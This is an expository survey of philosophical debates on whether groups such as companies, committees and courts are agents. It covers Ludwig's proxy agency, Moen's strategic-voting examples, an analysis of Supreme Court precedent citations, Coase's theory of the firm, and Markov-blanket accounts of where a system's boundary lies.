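Rupert suggests deciding such questions by looking at how scientists extend their models. For small swings, an ideal pendulum's acceleration is a = −kx, where x is its displacement and k is a constant. Adding friction gives a = −kx − cv, where v is its velocity and c is another constant, and an outside push makes it a = −kx − cv + F. This family of equations describes many physical systems, which is strong evidence that they are of one kind, harmonic oscillators. Connectionist models, in which simple units pass activation to one another, form another such family. A look-up table, which just stores an answer for every question, doesn't belong to it, because no reasonable series of adjustments would turn one into the other.

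A long enough series of small changes might connect almost any two models, so Rupert also suggests checking that the part they share helps explain the two systems. Researchers would vary whatever that part stands for in each system and see whether the models correctly predicted what else changed.

Rupert tentatively concludes that models of people and models of groups don't have enough in common to show that both have cognitive states, even of a very general kind. He does remove one possible objection to group minds, because on his account a mind needs no central controller. It is a set of mechanisms that work together, in overlapping combinations, to produce many sorts of intelligent behaviour. To walk round an obstacle, for instance, a person uses mechanisms that detect edges, judge distance and control movement. Rupert's measure of how far such mechanisms form a single system doesn't depend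 on their being inside one body. A company's lawyers, accountants and recruiters also work together in changing combinations, so a company might do well on this measure.

The demand for a shared model is reasonable when someone claims that companies have beliefs in the same sense as people. It is a weaker objection to the claim that companies are agents. Pettit counts a robot that sets bottles upright as an agent, and nobody supposes that its psychology is much like a human's. A shared model could also be found one day. One of Goldstone and Theiner's candidates for a shared mechanism is lateral inhibition, in which an active unit suppresses its neighbours. If adjusted versions of one model explained how both people and groups made decisions, Rupert's own test would begin to favour group cognition.

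### Many agents of one outcome

Kirk Ludwig's argument concerns what it means to say that a group did something. "We lifted a piano" might mean that each of us lifted it in turn, or that we lifted it together. Ludwig analyses the two meanings like this:

- **Separately:** for each of us, there was a lifting of the piano of which that person was an agent.
- **Together:** there was a lifting of the piano of which each of us was an agent.

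Let A(x, e) mean that x is an agent of event e, and let L(e) mean that the piano goes up in e. With x ranging over the members of the group, "separately" is ∀x∃e(A(x, e) ∧ L(e)) and "together" is ∃e∀x(A(x, e) ∧ L(e)). The formulas differ only in the order of "for each" (∀) and "there is" (∃). Lifting a piano together takes one event with several agents, and no further agent has to do any lifting. "We solved the crossword" works in the same way. If every joint action required a group agent, two people singing a duet would create a third agent with its own goals.

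On this analysis, when a group lifts a piano, the lifting has many agents. It is a mistake to conclude that the group itself is the agent just because a person who lifted the piano alone would be. Ludwig thinks Theiner and his co-authors make the same mistake when they argue that groups that solve the network colouring problem must be thinking, because a person who solved it would have to plan and backtrack.

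Ludwig doesn't think the parity principle, a test of whether we would accept the same process as cognitive in a single head, helps Theiner and his co-authors. If "the same process" just means one that gives the same results from the same starting point, the test leaves out what happens in between, which matters to whether something is thinking. If it includes what happens in between, we have to imagine 38 people making separate decisions inside one person's head, and it is far from obvious that this person would be thinking about the problem. A functionalist could look for a description detailed enough to exclude mere imitation but general enough to fit both people and groups. Ludwig replies that Theiner and his co-authors haven't supplied one.

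The people who wear paths between virtual cities don't even have a joint task. Suppose university planners wanted a short network of paths, and got one by controlling how visibly the grass wore down and how fast it grew back. The planners would then have solved the problem, using the walkers as their means. Without planners, nobody would have solved a problem, however convenient the paths turned out to be. Whatever paths appeared, we could think of some goal that they happened to serve. Ludwig compares this to finding a treasure chest on a walk, which may pay off the mortgage but isn't a solution to the problem of how to pay it.

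Ludwig also denies that a group must be thinking if it solves something that none of its members could solve alone. Three people might solve a problem by each spending a lifetime on it, starting where the last one stopped. They would never be alive at the same time, and only one of them would be thinking at any moment. This is a good counterexample to the general rule, but its relevance to institutions is less clear, because a research institute could exist throughout, keep the notes, and choose and pay each successor.

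### Acting through a spokesperson

In many institutional acts, most members appear to do nothing. When a company announces that it will close a factory, perhaps only one person speaks. Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, explains how this can still be something that the group does. In the simplest case:

1. The members agree on a spokesperson and a message.
2. The audience accepts the arrangement, at least tacitly, so both sides treat what she says in that role as committing the group.
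3. She delivers the message in circumstances where the audience can recognise that she is speaking in that role.
4. Her words then count as the group's announcement.

By authorising a spokesperson, a group's members help to make her words an announcement, so each member is one of the announcement's agents. Similarly, a $20 bill can serve as money only because people accept it as money.

A group can also leave decisions to its representatives. If a club asks its president to hire office staff and she chooses John Smith and Mary Jones, the club has hired them. The members intended to hire staff, but they didn't intend to hire those two people and may never have heard of them. Representatives can appoint further representatives, which is how large organisations act. Likewise, Microsoft hired Sally because people with the authority to hire chose her.

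New members are a difficulty for Ludwig's account because they had no part in appointing the people who already act for the group. Ludwig replies that joining an organisation means accepting its structure, much as someone can accept a contract without reading the small print. This makes a cleaner who started last week an agent, in a very thin sense, of the company's decision to file for bankruptcy. The reply also works badly for people whose membership is forced on them, a case that Ludwig leaves to his other work. He adds that, even if some members contribute nothing, his account requires only people acting in roles that they and the people they deal with accept.

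That reply weakens Ludwig's original analysis. "The company announced it" would no longer mean that every member was an agent of the announcement, only that one person's words counted as the company's under accepted rules. Pettit could agree with nearly all of this. He includes an authorised spokesperson among the elements of group agency, and he thinks that a company is an agent if its members keep it to its announcements for years and revise them when they conflict. Ludwig explains how a company can make an announcement without already having a mind, but this doesn't rule out that it acquires one by organising itself to live up to its announcements.

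Ludwig accepts that a group could in principle have mental states, but he argues against inferring a group mind from ordinary talk of group action. In *Do corporations have minds of their own?* (2017), he also argues against this inference for companies, although people often treat a company's agency as independent of the successive employees who fill its roles.

### Fictions or synchronised individuals

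Pettit (2014), in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, rejects three ways of denying that group agents are real. The first is that talk of group agents is metaphorical. The second is that the agency really belongs to some individual or set of individuals. The third is that we could explain the social world without mentioning group agents. Rupert comes closest to the third. Neither he nor Ludwig has to treat statements about groups as metaphors, since both can say that many such statements are literally true.

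Pettit's example of the three workers makes the metaphor view hard to sustain, because when their company buys the guard against all their wishes, its position isn't a figurative way of stating theirs. But an individualist can still explain the purchase by the workers' votes on the premises and their willingness to follow the procedure. A company can therefore disagree with all its members without being the further cause that Rupert asks for.

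Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, offers an individualist account of where group behaviour comes from. She relies on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's theory of how human morality evolved. According to this theory, a changing environment forced early humans to hunt together or starve about two million years ago, and they learned to pursue a goal with a partner while each played a different part. Chimpanzees hunt monkeys in groups, but each tries to get the catch for itself. Around 150,000 years ago, human groups became too large for everyone to know everyone else, and people began to coordinate with strangers by following conventions that everyone knew and expected others to know.

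Irina Spiegel sees both developments as ways in which individuals synchronise their intentions. Suppose some members of a group want to hunt antelope and others hares, and they can't do both. They settle on one, perhaps by following the majority, and she calls this kind of combined intention a norm. Similarly, when people say that Russia is the aggressor, she sees many individuals synchronising with one another to wage the war.

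List and Pettit say that describing a group as a single agent is often more economical. Spiegel agrees but thinks that this is only a convenience. She compares it to thermodynamics, which describes a gas far more simply than an account of all its particles would, even though physicists can derive its laws from the particles' behaviour. But the comparison doesn't support her conclusion that group agents aren't real, because physicists who explain temperature by the motion of particles don't conclude that gases have no temperature. She needs a further premise, such as Rupert's rule against duplicates within psychology.

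She also accuses List and Pettit of inventing a group mind to escape the discursive dilemma. In her view, they could say that the members have failed to form a group, or researchers could relax the conditions for combining judgements. But List and Pettit do recommend relaxing the conditions, and Pettit agrees that members who can't settle their conflicts have failed as a group. Both sides accept that the members' contributions and the procedure together determine the result, but they disagree about whether the result is the attitude of an additional agent.

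List and Pettit also base an argument for group agency on responsibility. They think we sometimes need to hold a group responsible because we can't identify the individuals at fault, or because blaming them would leave out the fault in how the group is organised. Spiegel tests this argument on Facebook, which the US Federal Trade Commission fined about five billion dollars for privacy violations, mainly because Cambridge Analytica had collected data on around 87 million users without their consent. She replies that holding a group responsible may be useful without showing that there is a group agent. She adds that the fine may fall on an employee who loses her job or an investor who loses his money, though neither knew what was going on. This is a fair complaint about the penalty, but it doesn't show that Facebook isn't an agent, since a fine on a person can also hurt relatives who did nothing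 wrong.

Facebook is also a difficult case for Spiegel's account. She presumes that some of its employees knew nothing about the violations, so they can't have synchronised their intentions on committing them. Her account requires only that the members all want to belong to the group, but someone who works there for the wage may barely want that. Unlike antelope hunters, who share a goal, the employees of a large company may have little in common except their employer. To extend her account from hunters to companies, Spiegel would need something like Ludwig's chains of authorisation.

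In *Proxy Responsibility*, Garcia-Godinez (2026) examines when the people who authorise an act, and the representatives who carry it out, are responsible for their contributions to it. An individualist could use such an account to ask who at Facebook had authority over users' data, and who had given them that authority. It would be harder to apply to the Bank of New England, where no single employee knew enough to be at fault.

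## Do the members' votes explain what the group decides?

The three workers whose company bought a guard against their wishes could have prevented the purchase if one of them had lied. Worker A thought the guard wouldn't work, but agreed with worker C that the danger was serious. If A had said that the danger was trivial, the majority would have rejected that premise, and all three workers would have kept their pay rise, as they wanted. The discursive dilemma arises only when members vote honestly even though this may lead the group to a decision they oppose.

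List and Pettit hold that a group's judgments depend partly on its procedure for combining members' votes. In *Eliminating Group Agency*, Moen (2021) replies that members who know the procedure will vote in whatever way gets them what they want, so their preferences determine the result and the procedure makes no difference.

### Honest and strategic votes on tenure

In Moen's main example, three academics decide whether to give a junior colleague tenure, a permanent post. They agree that the candidate should get it only if they find both good research and good teaching, and that these two things are enough. Their honest opinions are:

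| | Good researcher? | Good teacher? | Give tenure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If all three vote honestly, the outcome depends on the procedure. Under the premise-based procedure, the committee accepts both findings and gives tenure. Under the conclusion-based procedure, it refuses tenure, and in Moen's version it must overturn at least one of the findings to stay consistent. The distance-based procedure ends in a tie between giving tenure and two ways of refusing it.

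Now suppose that B and C care mainly about denying the candidate tenure. Under the premise-based procedure, B will say that the research is poor and C will say that the teaching is poor. Both findings then go against the candidate by two votes to one, and the committee refuses tenure. Under the conclusion-based procedure, B and C can get the same result by voting honestly.

Suppose instead that they care mainly about what the committee says about the candidate's work. Then the premise-based procedure gives them no reason to lie. But under the conclusion-based procedure, refusing tenure would force the committee to overturn one of its findings. B wants to keep the finding about research and C wants to keep the finding about teaching, so both vote for tenure although they think the candidate doesn't deserve it.

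| Procedure | All vote honestly | B and C care most about the decision | B and C care most about the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | Tenure | No tenure | Tenure |
| Conclusion-based | No tenure | No tenure | Tenure |
| Distance-based | Tie | No tenure | Tenure |

In each of the last two columns, every procedure gives the same answer. Moen concludes that the members are in control and that treating the committee as an agent would hide this.

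However, this result depends on B and C caring about the same thing. Suppose B cares about the decision and C about the findings. Under the premise-based procedure, B's lie about the research is enough to block tenure. Under the conclusion-based procedure, C votes with A and the candidate gets tenure. The outcome therefore depends on the procedure again, even though both B and C are willing to lie. Moen says members with mixed motives will still produce consistent judgements, but those judgements can differ from one procedure to another.

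Strategic voting can also leave the committee with a view that nobody holds. If B and C lie to block tenure under the premise-based procedure, the committee records that the candidate is neither a good researcher nor a good teacher. A rejects both findings, and B and C each accept only one. If the university later asked the committee to support the candidate for a teaching prize, its members would have to stand by the earlier finding or explain why they had changed it.

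B gains by misreporting the research only because the committee's decision has to follow from its findings. Moen's explanation therefore assumes that the group keeps its judgements consistent, which is much of what Pettit means by calling it an agent. Moen can reply that the members keep them consistent, and anyone who accepts Rupert's rule against duplicate causes will agree that the committee's own judgement is not an additional cause. The members' strategies explain how the committee reached its decision, but describing the committee as an agent is more useful for predicting what it will do next, since the finding will still bind it after B and C have left.

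### A party that denies what its members believe

Moen thinks strategic voting can do more damage than this, because it can make a group's beliefs false. He imagines a political party with three members that uses the premise-based procedure. The members agree that the party should support cuts in greenhouse gas emissions if emissions cause global warming, cuts won't harm the economy, and cuts won't restrict people's liberty too much.

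| | Emissions cause warming? | Economy safe? | Liberty safe? | Support cuts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A believes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B believes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C believes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Party's position after B and C vote strategically | No | No | No | No |

B and C want the party to oppose cuts, so they vote against every premise. They don't need to deny global warming, because rejecting either of the other premises would be enough. But members who don't know how the others will vote are safest rejecting every premise. The party therefore denies global warming, a fact all its members accept.

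To use Dennett's intentional stance, we assume that an agent mostly believes what its evidence supports. When it gets something wrong, we look for an explanation, such as evidence that was misleading or too hard to collect. Moen says that the party's mistake has no such explanation, because the evidence is plain and every member accepts it. We can understand the mistake only by looking at why the members voted as they did, and he thinks this means the party is not an agent.

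But the party is easy to understand as an agent that doesn't want to cut emissions and says whatever supports that position. Similarly, a man who doesn't want to give up his car may insist that exhaust fumes are harmless, and we still consider him an agent. We could ask whether he or the party is lying or believes the claim. If the party moved its headquarters to higher ground because it expected the sea to rise, that would be a reason to think it believed in global warming after all.

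Moen accepts that agents can have some false beliefs, since otherwise no human would be an agent. How much his example counts against group agency depends on how often members mislead their own groups about plain facts. He shows that they can have a reason to do so, but doesn't estimate how often they do. A party that got one fact wrong for the sake of a policy would still be fairly predictable, but if its members misreported most of what they knew, it could hardly act effectively.

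### Giving members a reason to be honest

List and Pettit knew that members might vote strategically, and Moen discusses their suggestions for preventing it. But Franz Dietrich and Christian List proved that, unless one member is a dictator, someone can sometimes gain influence by lying under any rule that always gives complete and consistent judgements on connected questions and never responds to a change in votes by moving the opposite way. A group can still try to ensure that nobody wants to lie.

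One way to give members a reason to vote honestly is to match the procedure to what they care about. A committee can use the premise-based procedure if its members care about the findings, and the conclusion-based procedure if they care about the decision. Moen answers that this doesn't help List and Pettit, because members with those preferences would have reached the same decision under the other procedure by lying. Matching the procedure also fails when some members care about the findings and others about the decision. For such groups, Dietrich and List showed that the only procedures that remove the reason to lie are ones nobody would want, such as making one member a dictator or overruling the members even when they all agree.

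List and Pettit also suggest changing what members care about. If the members of the tenure committee came to value honesty for its own sake, the procedure would determine the result, and Moen agrees that the group would then control its own judgements in the way they describe. List and Pettit propose a culture in which members approve of honest voting and disapprove of strategic voting. Moen says this would work only if members knew one another's real opinions, wanted one another's approval, and gave that approval for honesty. He doubts the last condition most, because in both of his examples the majority gets what it wants by lying and has little reason to disapprove of dishonesty.

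That is a fair objection to relying on approval alone, but many groups also make lying difficult. A tenure committee may have to write a report that cites the candidate's publications and student evaluations. If B calls the research poor, outside reviewers who praised it may ask why, and B may have trouble arguing the opposite when a similar candidate comes up next year. Such rules don't guarantee honesty, because a clever member can find a respectable reason for almost any vote. But they make Moen's assumption that members can misreport freely less realistic for groups that publish their reasons than for groups that vote by secret ballot.

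Strategic voting also threatens some parts of the case for group agency more than others. Pettit's five elements of group agency don't include sincere voting, and Moen himself says strategic voting leaves a group's judgements consistent. Moen's stronger objection is to the claim that the group controls those judgements independently of its members. He makes the same objection to Pettit's straw-vote procedure, because he sees the members' discussion as bargaining between individuals.

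### How later judges treat the Supreme Court

The US Supreme Court publishes its members' votes and reasons, so researchers can compare them with the Court's decisions. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* uses these records to test whether judges treat the Court as an agent with coherent reasons of its own. The economist Daniel L. Chen hosts the unsigned, undated manuscript on his web page. It was available there by October 2025, and its analysis uses GPT-5, a language model OpenAI released that August.

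In *National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater Transfer* (1949), the US Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold a law that let residents of Washington, DC, sue people from the states in federal court. Three of the five justices relied on Congress's power to govern the District. The other two rejected that reason and said that the District counted as a state for this purpose. The four dissenters accepted neither reason, so a majority upheld the law even though most of the justices rejected each argument for it.

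The researchers looked for cases where a majority agreed on a legal holding but split over the premise that supported it. They reasoned that judges who see the Court as a rational agent should give its holding and its stated premise equal authority, while judges who see only a count of votes should give the holding more authority, because only the holding had majority support.

Matthew Hitt had already identified 146 dilemmas in cases from 1946 to 2010, but only five had this structure. To find more, the researchers gave definitions of the dilemmas to o3, an earlier OpenAI model, which picked out 24 candidates from public databases. They checked these by hand and kept 15, four of which were among Hitt's five. Combining the two sets gave 16 cases, but two were too recent for the citation database, which left 14.

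GPT-5 then classified each later citation of a holding or premise as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers ignored the neutral citations and averaged the rest to score each holding and premise. Within each case, they compared the score of the majority's holding with the scores of two rival premises. One premise came from the plurality opinion, which announced the Court's decision, and the other came from the concurrence, written by justices who reached the same result for different reasons.

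| | Compared with the plurality's premise | Compared with the concurrence's premise |
|---|---|---|
| Median advantage of the majority's holding | 0.034 | 0.030 |
| Mean advantage | 0.023 | 0.073 |
| Cases in which it scored higher, lower, the same | 9, 3, 2 | 11, 2, 1 |
| p-value given in the manuscript's table | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| p-value given in its text | 0.036 | 0.010 |
| p-value counting only wins and losses | 0.073 | 0.011 |

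A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this favourable if there were really no difference. The p-values in the manuscript's table and text differ slightly, but this is harmless. Those in the table match an exact calculation of the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which takes account of the relative sizes of the differences, and those in the text match a common approximation to the test.

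The evidence that the majority's holding does better than both premises is weaker. The researchers judged this joint claim by the less favourable of the two win-and-loss tests, which gives p = 0.073, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Counting ties as losses raises p to 0.212. The majority's holding beat both premises in 7 of the 14 cases. If the three were equal, it would come first in about a third of cases, and it would do so in at least 7 of 14 by chance about 15 per cent of the time.

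The differences are also small. If a positive citation scores 1 and a negative one −1, an advantage of 0.034 means fewer than two extra favourable citations per hundred. In the comparison with the plurality's premise, the largest difference favoured the premise, by 0.200 in *Shady Grove v. Allstate*. The manuscript converts its main result into a probability of about 80 per cent that the majority's holding will outscore the plurality's premise in a randomly chosen case, but the holding did so in 9 of the 14 cases, or 64 per cent.

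### What else could explain the citations

*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* concludes that the theory of law and courts "reflects an individualistic logic, not a collectivist one". Even if the difference is real, it has other possible explanations. The majority's holding is easier to accept than either premise because either one is enough to support it. A judge who thinks it absurd to call Washington, DC, a state can still agree that its residents may sue. The same difference could appear in the opinions of a single judge whose conclusions were sounder than her arguments. The researchers could test this by looking at cases in which a majority supported both the holding and its premise. If later judges still cited the holding more favourably than the premise, the number of votes would not explain the difference.

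American judges also have a rule for reading divided decisions. *Courts as Multivocal Group Agents* (Rich and Knowlton, 2025) describes this "narrowest grounds" rule, under which lower courts follow the points on which a majority of the justices clearly agree, provided that those justices also support the same outcome. In the paper's example, nine judges interpret a law on hospital funding. Four say it requires more money for hospitals that serve large populations, two say it requires more for all hospitals, and three say it requires no increase. Six judges therefore agree that hospitals serving large populations must get more, so lower courts follow that point.

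A lower court that applies this rule will favour majority-backed holdings whether or not it considers the Court an agent. Rich and Knowlton report that Canadian courts have had much less explicit guidance. Repeating the study in Canada would therefore show whether the pattern depends on the American rule.

The language model's classifications are another source of doubt, because the researchers checked its list of cases by hand but report no similar check of how it classified the citations. They also set aside whether the justices voted sincerely, since later judges have to rely on what the justices wrote. That is reasonable for a study of how judges read precedents, but it means the results can't show whether Moen is right about strategic voting.

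Even an opinion a majority signs may not express a view the majority shares. Cape and Kastellec (2026), in *Precedent and Bargaining on the U.S. Supreme Court*, describe a dispute over whether an opinion's content reflects the position of the median justice, the median member of the majority or the author. Each theory attributes the content to one justice's position, though bargaining with colleagues may determine whose position prevails. Cape and Kastellec propose to settle the dispute by examining when the Court later treats its own precedents negatively.

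The study's largest limitation is that its group is the Supreme Court, which decides outcomes by majority vote and has no rule requiring its reasons to be consistent. List and Pettit's theorem implies that such a group will sometimes contradict itself. If later judges don't find a coherent set of reasons behind the Court's divided decisions, the Court may be a poor agent in those cases. That wouldn't show that a company whose board checks each decision against earlier ones is also a poor agent. A better test would use a group that votes on premises and accepts the conclusion they imply, to see whether outsiders hold the group to that conclusion even when most of its members reject it.

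Rich and Knowlton think courts are still probably group agents, because a court can keep both its votes on the issues and its vote on the outcome. Suppose a convicted man appeals on the grounds that the police coerced his confession and that the court chose the jury improperly. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. Most of the judges find no coercion and most find nothing wrong with the jury, but the first two vote to give him a remedy, so he gets one. Later courts can still use the majority's findings on each issue. A city council deciding whether to close a road would have to choose between its votes on the reasons and its vote on the closure, because it has only one decision to make.

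This explains why courts can keep working with inconsistent votes, but it doesn't make the votes consistent. Rich and Knowlton admit that, on one interpretation, the court has still acted irrationally. If the man's lawyers asked what the court thought had gone wrong at his trial, no answer would be accepted by a majority of the judges. Pettit's test is whether others can hold a group to what it has said. By that test, such a court would do badly on this question even if it did well on others.

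### Agency without full rationality

Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, accepts that groups act but denies that they have to be rational in the way people are. He agrees with List and Pettit that the groups we talk about can't always have intentions that are both rational and determined by a rule applied to the members' attitudes. List and Pettit keep the rationality, and on Flanagan's reading they conclude that such a rule doesn't determine every group intention. He draws the opposite conclusion:

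1. Not every intention that we identify in a group is both rational and determined by such a rule.
2. We can identify a group's intention only by using such a rule.
3. Therefore, some of the group intentions that we identify are not rational.

He argues for the second step by comparing how we learn what people and groups intend. A woman can tell us that she intends to move house, so we don't need to know what her neurons are doing. A group can't speak for itself, so its spokesperson has to find out what it intends. Flanagan thinks this requires knowing the members' votes and the rule that turns them into a decision. People seem to do this with courts, saying that a court has decided a case because most of its judges voted for that outcome, even when the published reasons conflict. The result in *Tidewater* was the Court's, although Felix Frankfurter complained in his dissent that "conflicting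 minorities in combination bring to pass a result".

Flanagan thinks a group's intentions needn't follow from its beliefs about the reasons for acting, but its preferences must at least not be circular. Suppose one majority on a council prefers a new library to a park, another prefers the park to a car park, and a third prefers the car park to the library. We wouldn't say that the council intended to build any of them.

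The second step of the argument seems too strong. If a company surveys a site, gets planning permission and orders steel, a competitor doesn't need to know who voted for a factory to conclude that the company intends to build one. Flanagan says that behaviour other than speech may reveal anger but not a decision such as offering someone a contract, yet a long series of coordinated actions can be good evidence of a plan. Pettit would also deny that a spokesperson merely reports on the group, because an authorised announcement helps to make the intention the group's. Flanagan could answer that the authorisation is a rule, but then we would no longer need to know the members' attitudes to the particular decision.

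If Flanagan is right, groups are also agents in a weaker sense than List and Pettit suppose. An agent is supposed to act on its view of the world, and a court that grants a remedy after rejecting every reason for it has not acted on its view. We can still say that the court acted, since the man gets his remedy, but the reasons for that act belong to the individual judges.

The conclusion doesn't apply equally to every procedure. The workers' company follows a rule and still reaches a consistent set of judgements that no worker holds. Flanagan calls such judgements merely consistent, because the rule settles the conflict in advance and nobody reflects on it. He accepts that members do reflect when they vote on which of their conflicting judgements to revise, and that the result would presumably be rational as well as determined by a rule. But he objects that people don't usually refer to such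 a vote when they attribute intentions to groups. This is true of the Supreme Court, which doesn't vote again when its reasons conflict, but less clearly true of a company whose finance director sends conflicting decisions back to the board.

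## Where an institution begins and ends

The members of a three-person tenure committee are easy to identify. Those of most companies are harder to identify, which makes it difficult to say how a company's decisions depend on its members. An imaginary parcel firm, for example, employs 60 people at a depot, pays 200 self-employed drivers by the parcel and rents software that plans their routes. Another company owns all its shares. Customers also do some of the work by typing in addresses and reporting parcels that never arrived.

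### Four answers for one firm

In law, a company is a person distinct from everyone connected with it. A landowner named Macaura sold his timber to a company whose shares he and his nominees held, but insured the timber in his own name. After the timber burned, the House of Lords held in 1925 that he could not claim for it because it belonged to the company. The law also has rules about whose conduct counts as the company's. In common-law countries, an employer is usually liable for harm that employees do in the course of their work, but much less often for harm that independent contractors do.

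If the company consists of its members, it includes an investor who has never seen the depot but not the depot manager, because in British company law a company's members are its shareholders. If it consists of everyone under its authority, it includes the self-employed drivers, who follow instructions from an app about which parcels to take and in what order. A boundary based on the flow of information includes the software and the customers, since the depot can't plan a day's work without them. Boer and Sileno argue that when a business lets software carry out contracts or manage supplies, the software's design also distributes powers, duties and opportunities to contest decisions, which are institutional functions.

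| | Does the law usually treat their work as the firm's? | Are they members in company law? | Do they take the firm's instructions? | Does daily planning depend on information from them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot staff | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Self-employed drivers | Often not | No | Mostly | Yes |
| Rented software | The firm answers for using it | No | It follows the firm's settings | Yes |
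| Parent company | No | Yes | No, it appoints the directors | Hardly |
| Customers | No | No | No | Yes |

Prices can coordinate people's work without firms, but the economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) that firms exist because using a market has costs, such as finding out prices and negotiating a contract for each job. A firm avoids some of these costs by having a manager direct the work. In his account, a firm's boundary is set by how far it grows before organising one more transaction inside the firm costs as much as buying the same thing outside.

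Suppose a parcel firm pays a garage £400 to service a van and spends another £60 choosing the garage and checking its work. If the firm can do the job itself for £430, including supervision, it should hire a mechanic. But managers make more mistakes as they take on more kinds of work. If those mistakes push the cost above £460, the firm should go back to the garage.

For Coase, then, the firm ends where prices, rather than managers, coordinate the work. The drivers fall on both sides of this boundary, because the firm pays them a price per parcel but also directs their work. Better software doesn't necessarily settle whether they are part of the firm, since it can make both contractors and employees cheaper to manage.

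Coase's boundary also differs from the one that matters most for group agency. On Pettit's account, a company is an agent because it forms positions, keeps them consistent and answers for them. An outside accountant who tells the board every month which of its plans conflict seems to be part of that process, even if the company pays her the market price. A parent company may play no part in it except to appoint the directors.

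### Drawing the line with probabilities

Some researchers hope to find an agent's boundary in the pattern of influences between it and its surroundings. They use the Markov blanket, a concept that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988 for statistical inference. A blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes what is inside a system statistically independent of what is outside:

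p(internal, external | blanket) = p(internal | blanket) × p(external | blanket)

The bar means "given". If you know the blanket's state, observing the inside tells you nothing more about the outside, and vice versa. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) notes that some writers call any set with this property a blanket and reserve "Markov boundary" for the smallest one.

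Suppose the parcel firm's planners learn about customers only from a weekly sales report, and affect them only through orders to drivers. The reports and orders together are then the blanket. When the report predicts a busy week, it is right 80 per cent of the time. Planners who read such a report prepare for a busy week 90 per cent of the time and otherwise overlook it. Once we know what the report predicted, finding out whether the planners prepared would not change the 80 per cent, so the chance that the week is busy and the planners are ready is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent. Similarly, once we know the orders, learning the planners' intentions would not help us predict what happens to customers.

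Now an employee called Nadia starts having lunch with customers, who tell her privately whether they expect a busy week. They are always right, and the planners believe her over the report. When the report predicts a busy week, customers are still busy 80 per cent of the time, but the planners now prepare in exactly the weeks when customers are busy, so both happen together 80 per cent of the time. The formula requires 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent, so the reports and orders are no longer a blanket.

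We can repair the blanket by adding what customers tell Nadia, which places her inside the company. Adding what Nadia tells the planners works equally well, but places her outside with the customers. Both repairs work because any link in a chain of messages can separate the two ends. We can use the formula to show that the old boundary is incomplete, but not to decide whether Nadia is part of the company.

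*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection* defines an object's type by how its boundary behaves over time. If we replaced everything inside the object without changing that behaviour, its type would stay the same. By this standard, a parcel firm run by a board and one run by a domineering owner would be of the same type if the same reports led to the same orders with the same probabilities. Defenders of group agency usually want to distinguish these firms, because the beliefs and plans in the second may be the owner's rather than the firm's.

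### A boundary around simulated birds

Maisto, Nuzzi and Pezzulo (2025), in *What the flock knows that the birds do not*, studied a boundary that forms as a group organises itself. They simulated 100 birds on a ten-by-ten grid, one per cell, each heading in one of four directions. They modelled each bird using active inference, a theory in which agents act and update their beliefs to reduce the mismatch between prediction and observation. Each bird infers which way to head from its neighbours' headings and has no representation of a flock. Over a few steps, large groups come to face the same way.

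To find the flock's boundary, the researchers linked birds that had shared a heading, with stronger links between those that had done so more often. They then used a standard method for splitting a network at its weakest point, which gives each bird a score. In a chain of five people who talk only to their neighbours, for example, the two at one end get positive scores, the two at the other end negative scores, and the person in the middle zero. The researchers treated the birds with scores nearest zero, typically the closest 10 to 20 per cent, as the blanket. Birds with strongly positive scores were inside the flock, and those with strongly negative scores were outside. Blanket birds with stronger links to the inside counted as "active", and the others as "sensory".

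The researchers then made a predator appear briefly at a random place at step 5, before much of a flock had formed, and again at step 35. Birds near it became stressed and fled in random directions, and the stress spread to their neighbours. The researchers used 468 of 500 runs to measure how well the birds' headings were aligned. In 1,000 runs, they also measured how much the headings of each pair of birds revealed about which quarter of the grid the predator was in.

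They were looking for synergy, which is information that two sources give only in combination. Suppose two clerks each hold a card marked 0 or 1, and a parcel is in the left store if the cards match and the right store if they don't. Seeing only one card gives no clue to where the parcel is, but seeing both is enough to find it.

| | Predator at step 5 | Predator at step 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment of headings | Rises briefly, then falls | Falls sooner, from a higher level |
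| Average stress | Jumps, then fades | Jumps, then fades |
| Synergy, averaged over all pairs | Within the range expected by chance | Above that range |
| Synergy at different distances | Above chance for adjacent birds only | Above chance at 1, 3 and 5 cells, but not at 7 |

Maisto and his co-authors conclude that the flock has a primitive joint agency and implicit knowledge of the predator beyond what individual birds have. The results support a weaker conclusion. Because the researchers fix the size of the blanket as a percentage, their method would also draw one around birds with random headings. The method relies on shared headings and doesn't directly test whether the inside and outside are independent given the blanket. The researchers measure the quicker reaction to the second predator as a quicker loss of alignment, and a large flock has more alignment to lose.

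The claim about knowledge also depends on what the researchers counted as a bird's state. They included its heading but not its stress. Stress starts near the predator, so one bird's stress would probably reveal something about where the predator was. An analyst with 1,000 runs can extract information from a pair of headings, but the birds flee at random, and nothing in the simulation shows the flock combining headings to locate the predator.

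Applying the method to a company would raise a more basic difficulty, because the birds inside a flock are those that behave alike, whereas a company divides its work. A parcel driver behaves much more like a rival firm's drivers than like the accountant at his own depot, so grouping people by similar behaviour might put the drivers of both firms in one group and the accountants in another. A company also keeps its legal boundary when its staff have conflicting aims, while a flock no longer exists once its birds lose their alignment. Maisto and colleagues leave open how their minimal joint agency relates to the kind that involves shared plans and intentions, and how far nested blankets can help explain institutions.

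### Are the boundaries in the world or in the model?

A depot contains teams, and the company that runs it may belong to a corporate group. Ramstead, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2019), in *Multiscale integration*, argue that the boundaries of all cognitive systems nest in this way. Cells, organs and organisms each have a Markov blanket, as does an organism together with the surroundings it has adapted to. None of these is the mind's one true boundary. The relevant boundary depends on what researchers are studying and want to explain, and for some questions it is right to stop at the brain. Perception and action still connect a system to what lies outside its blanket.

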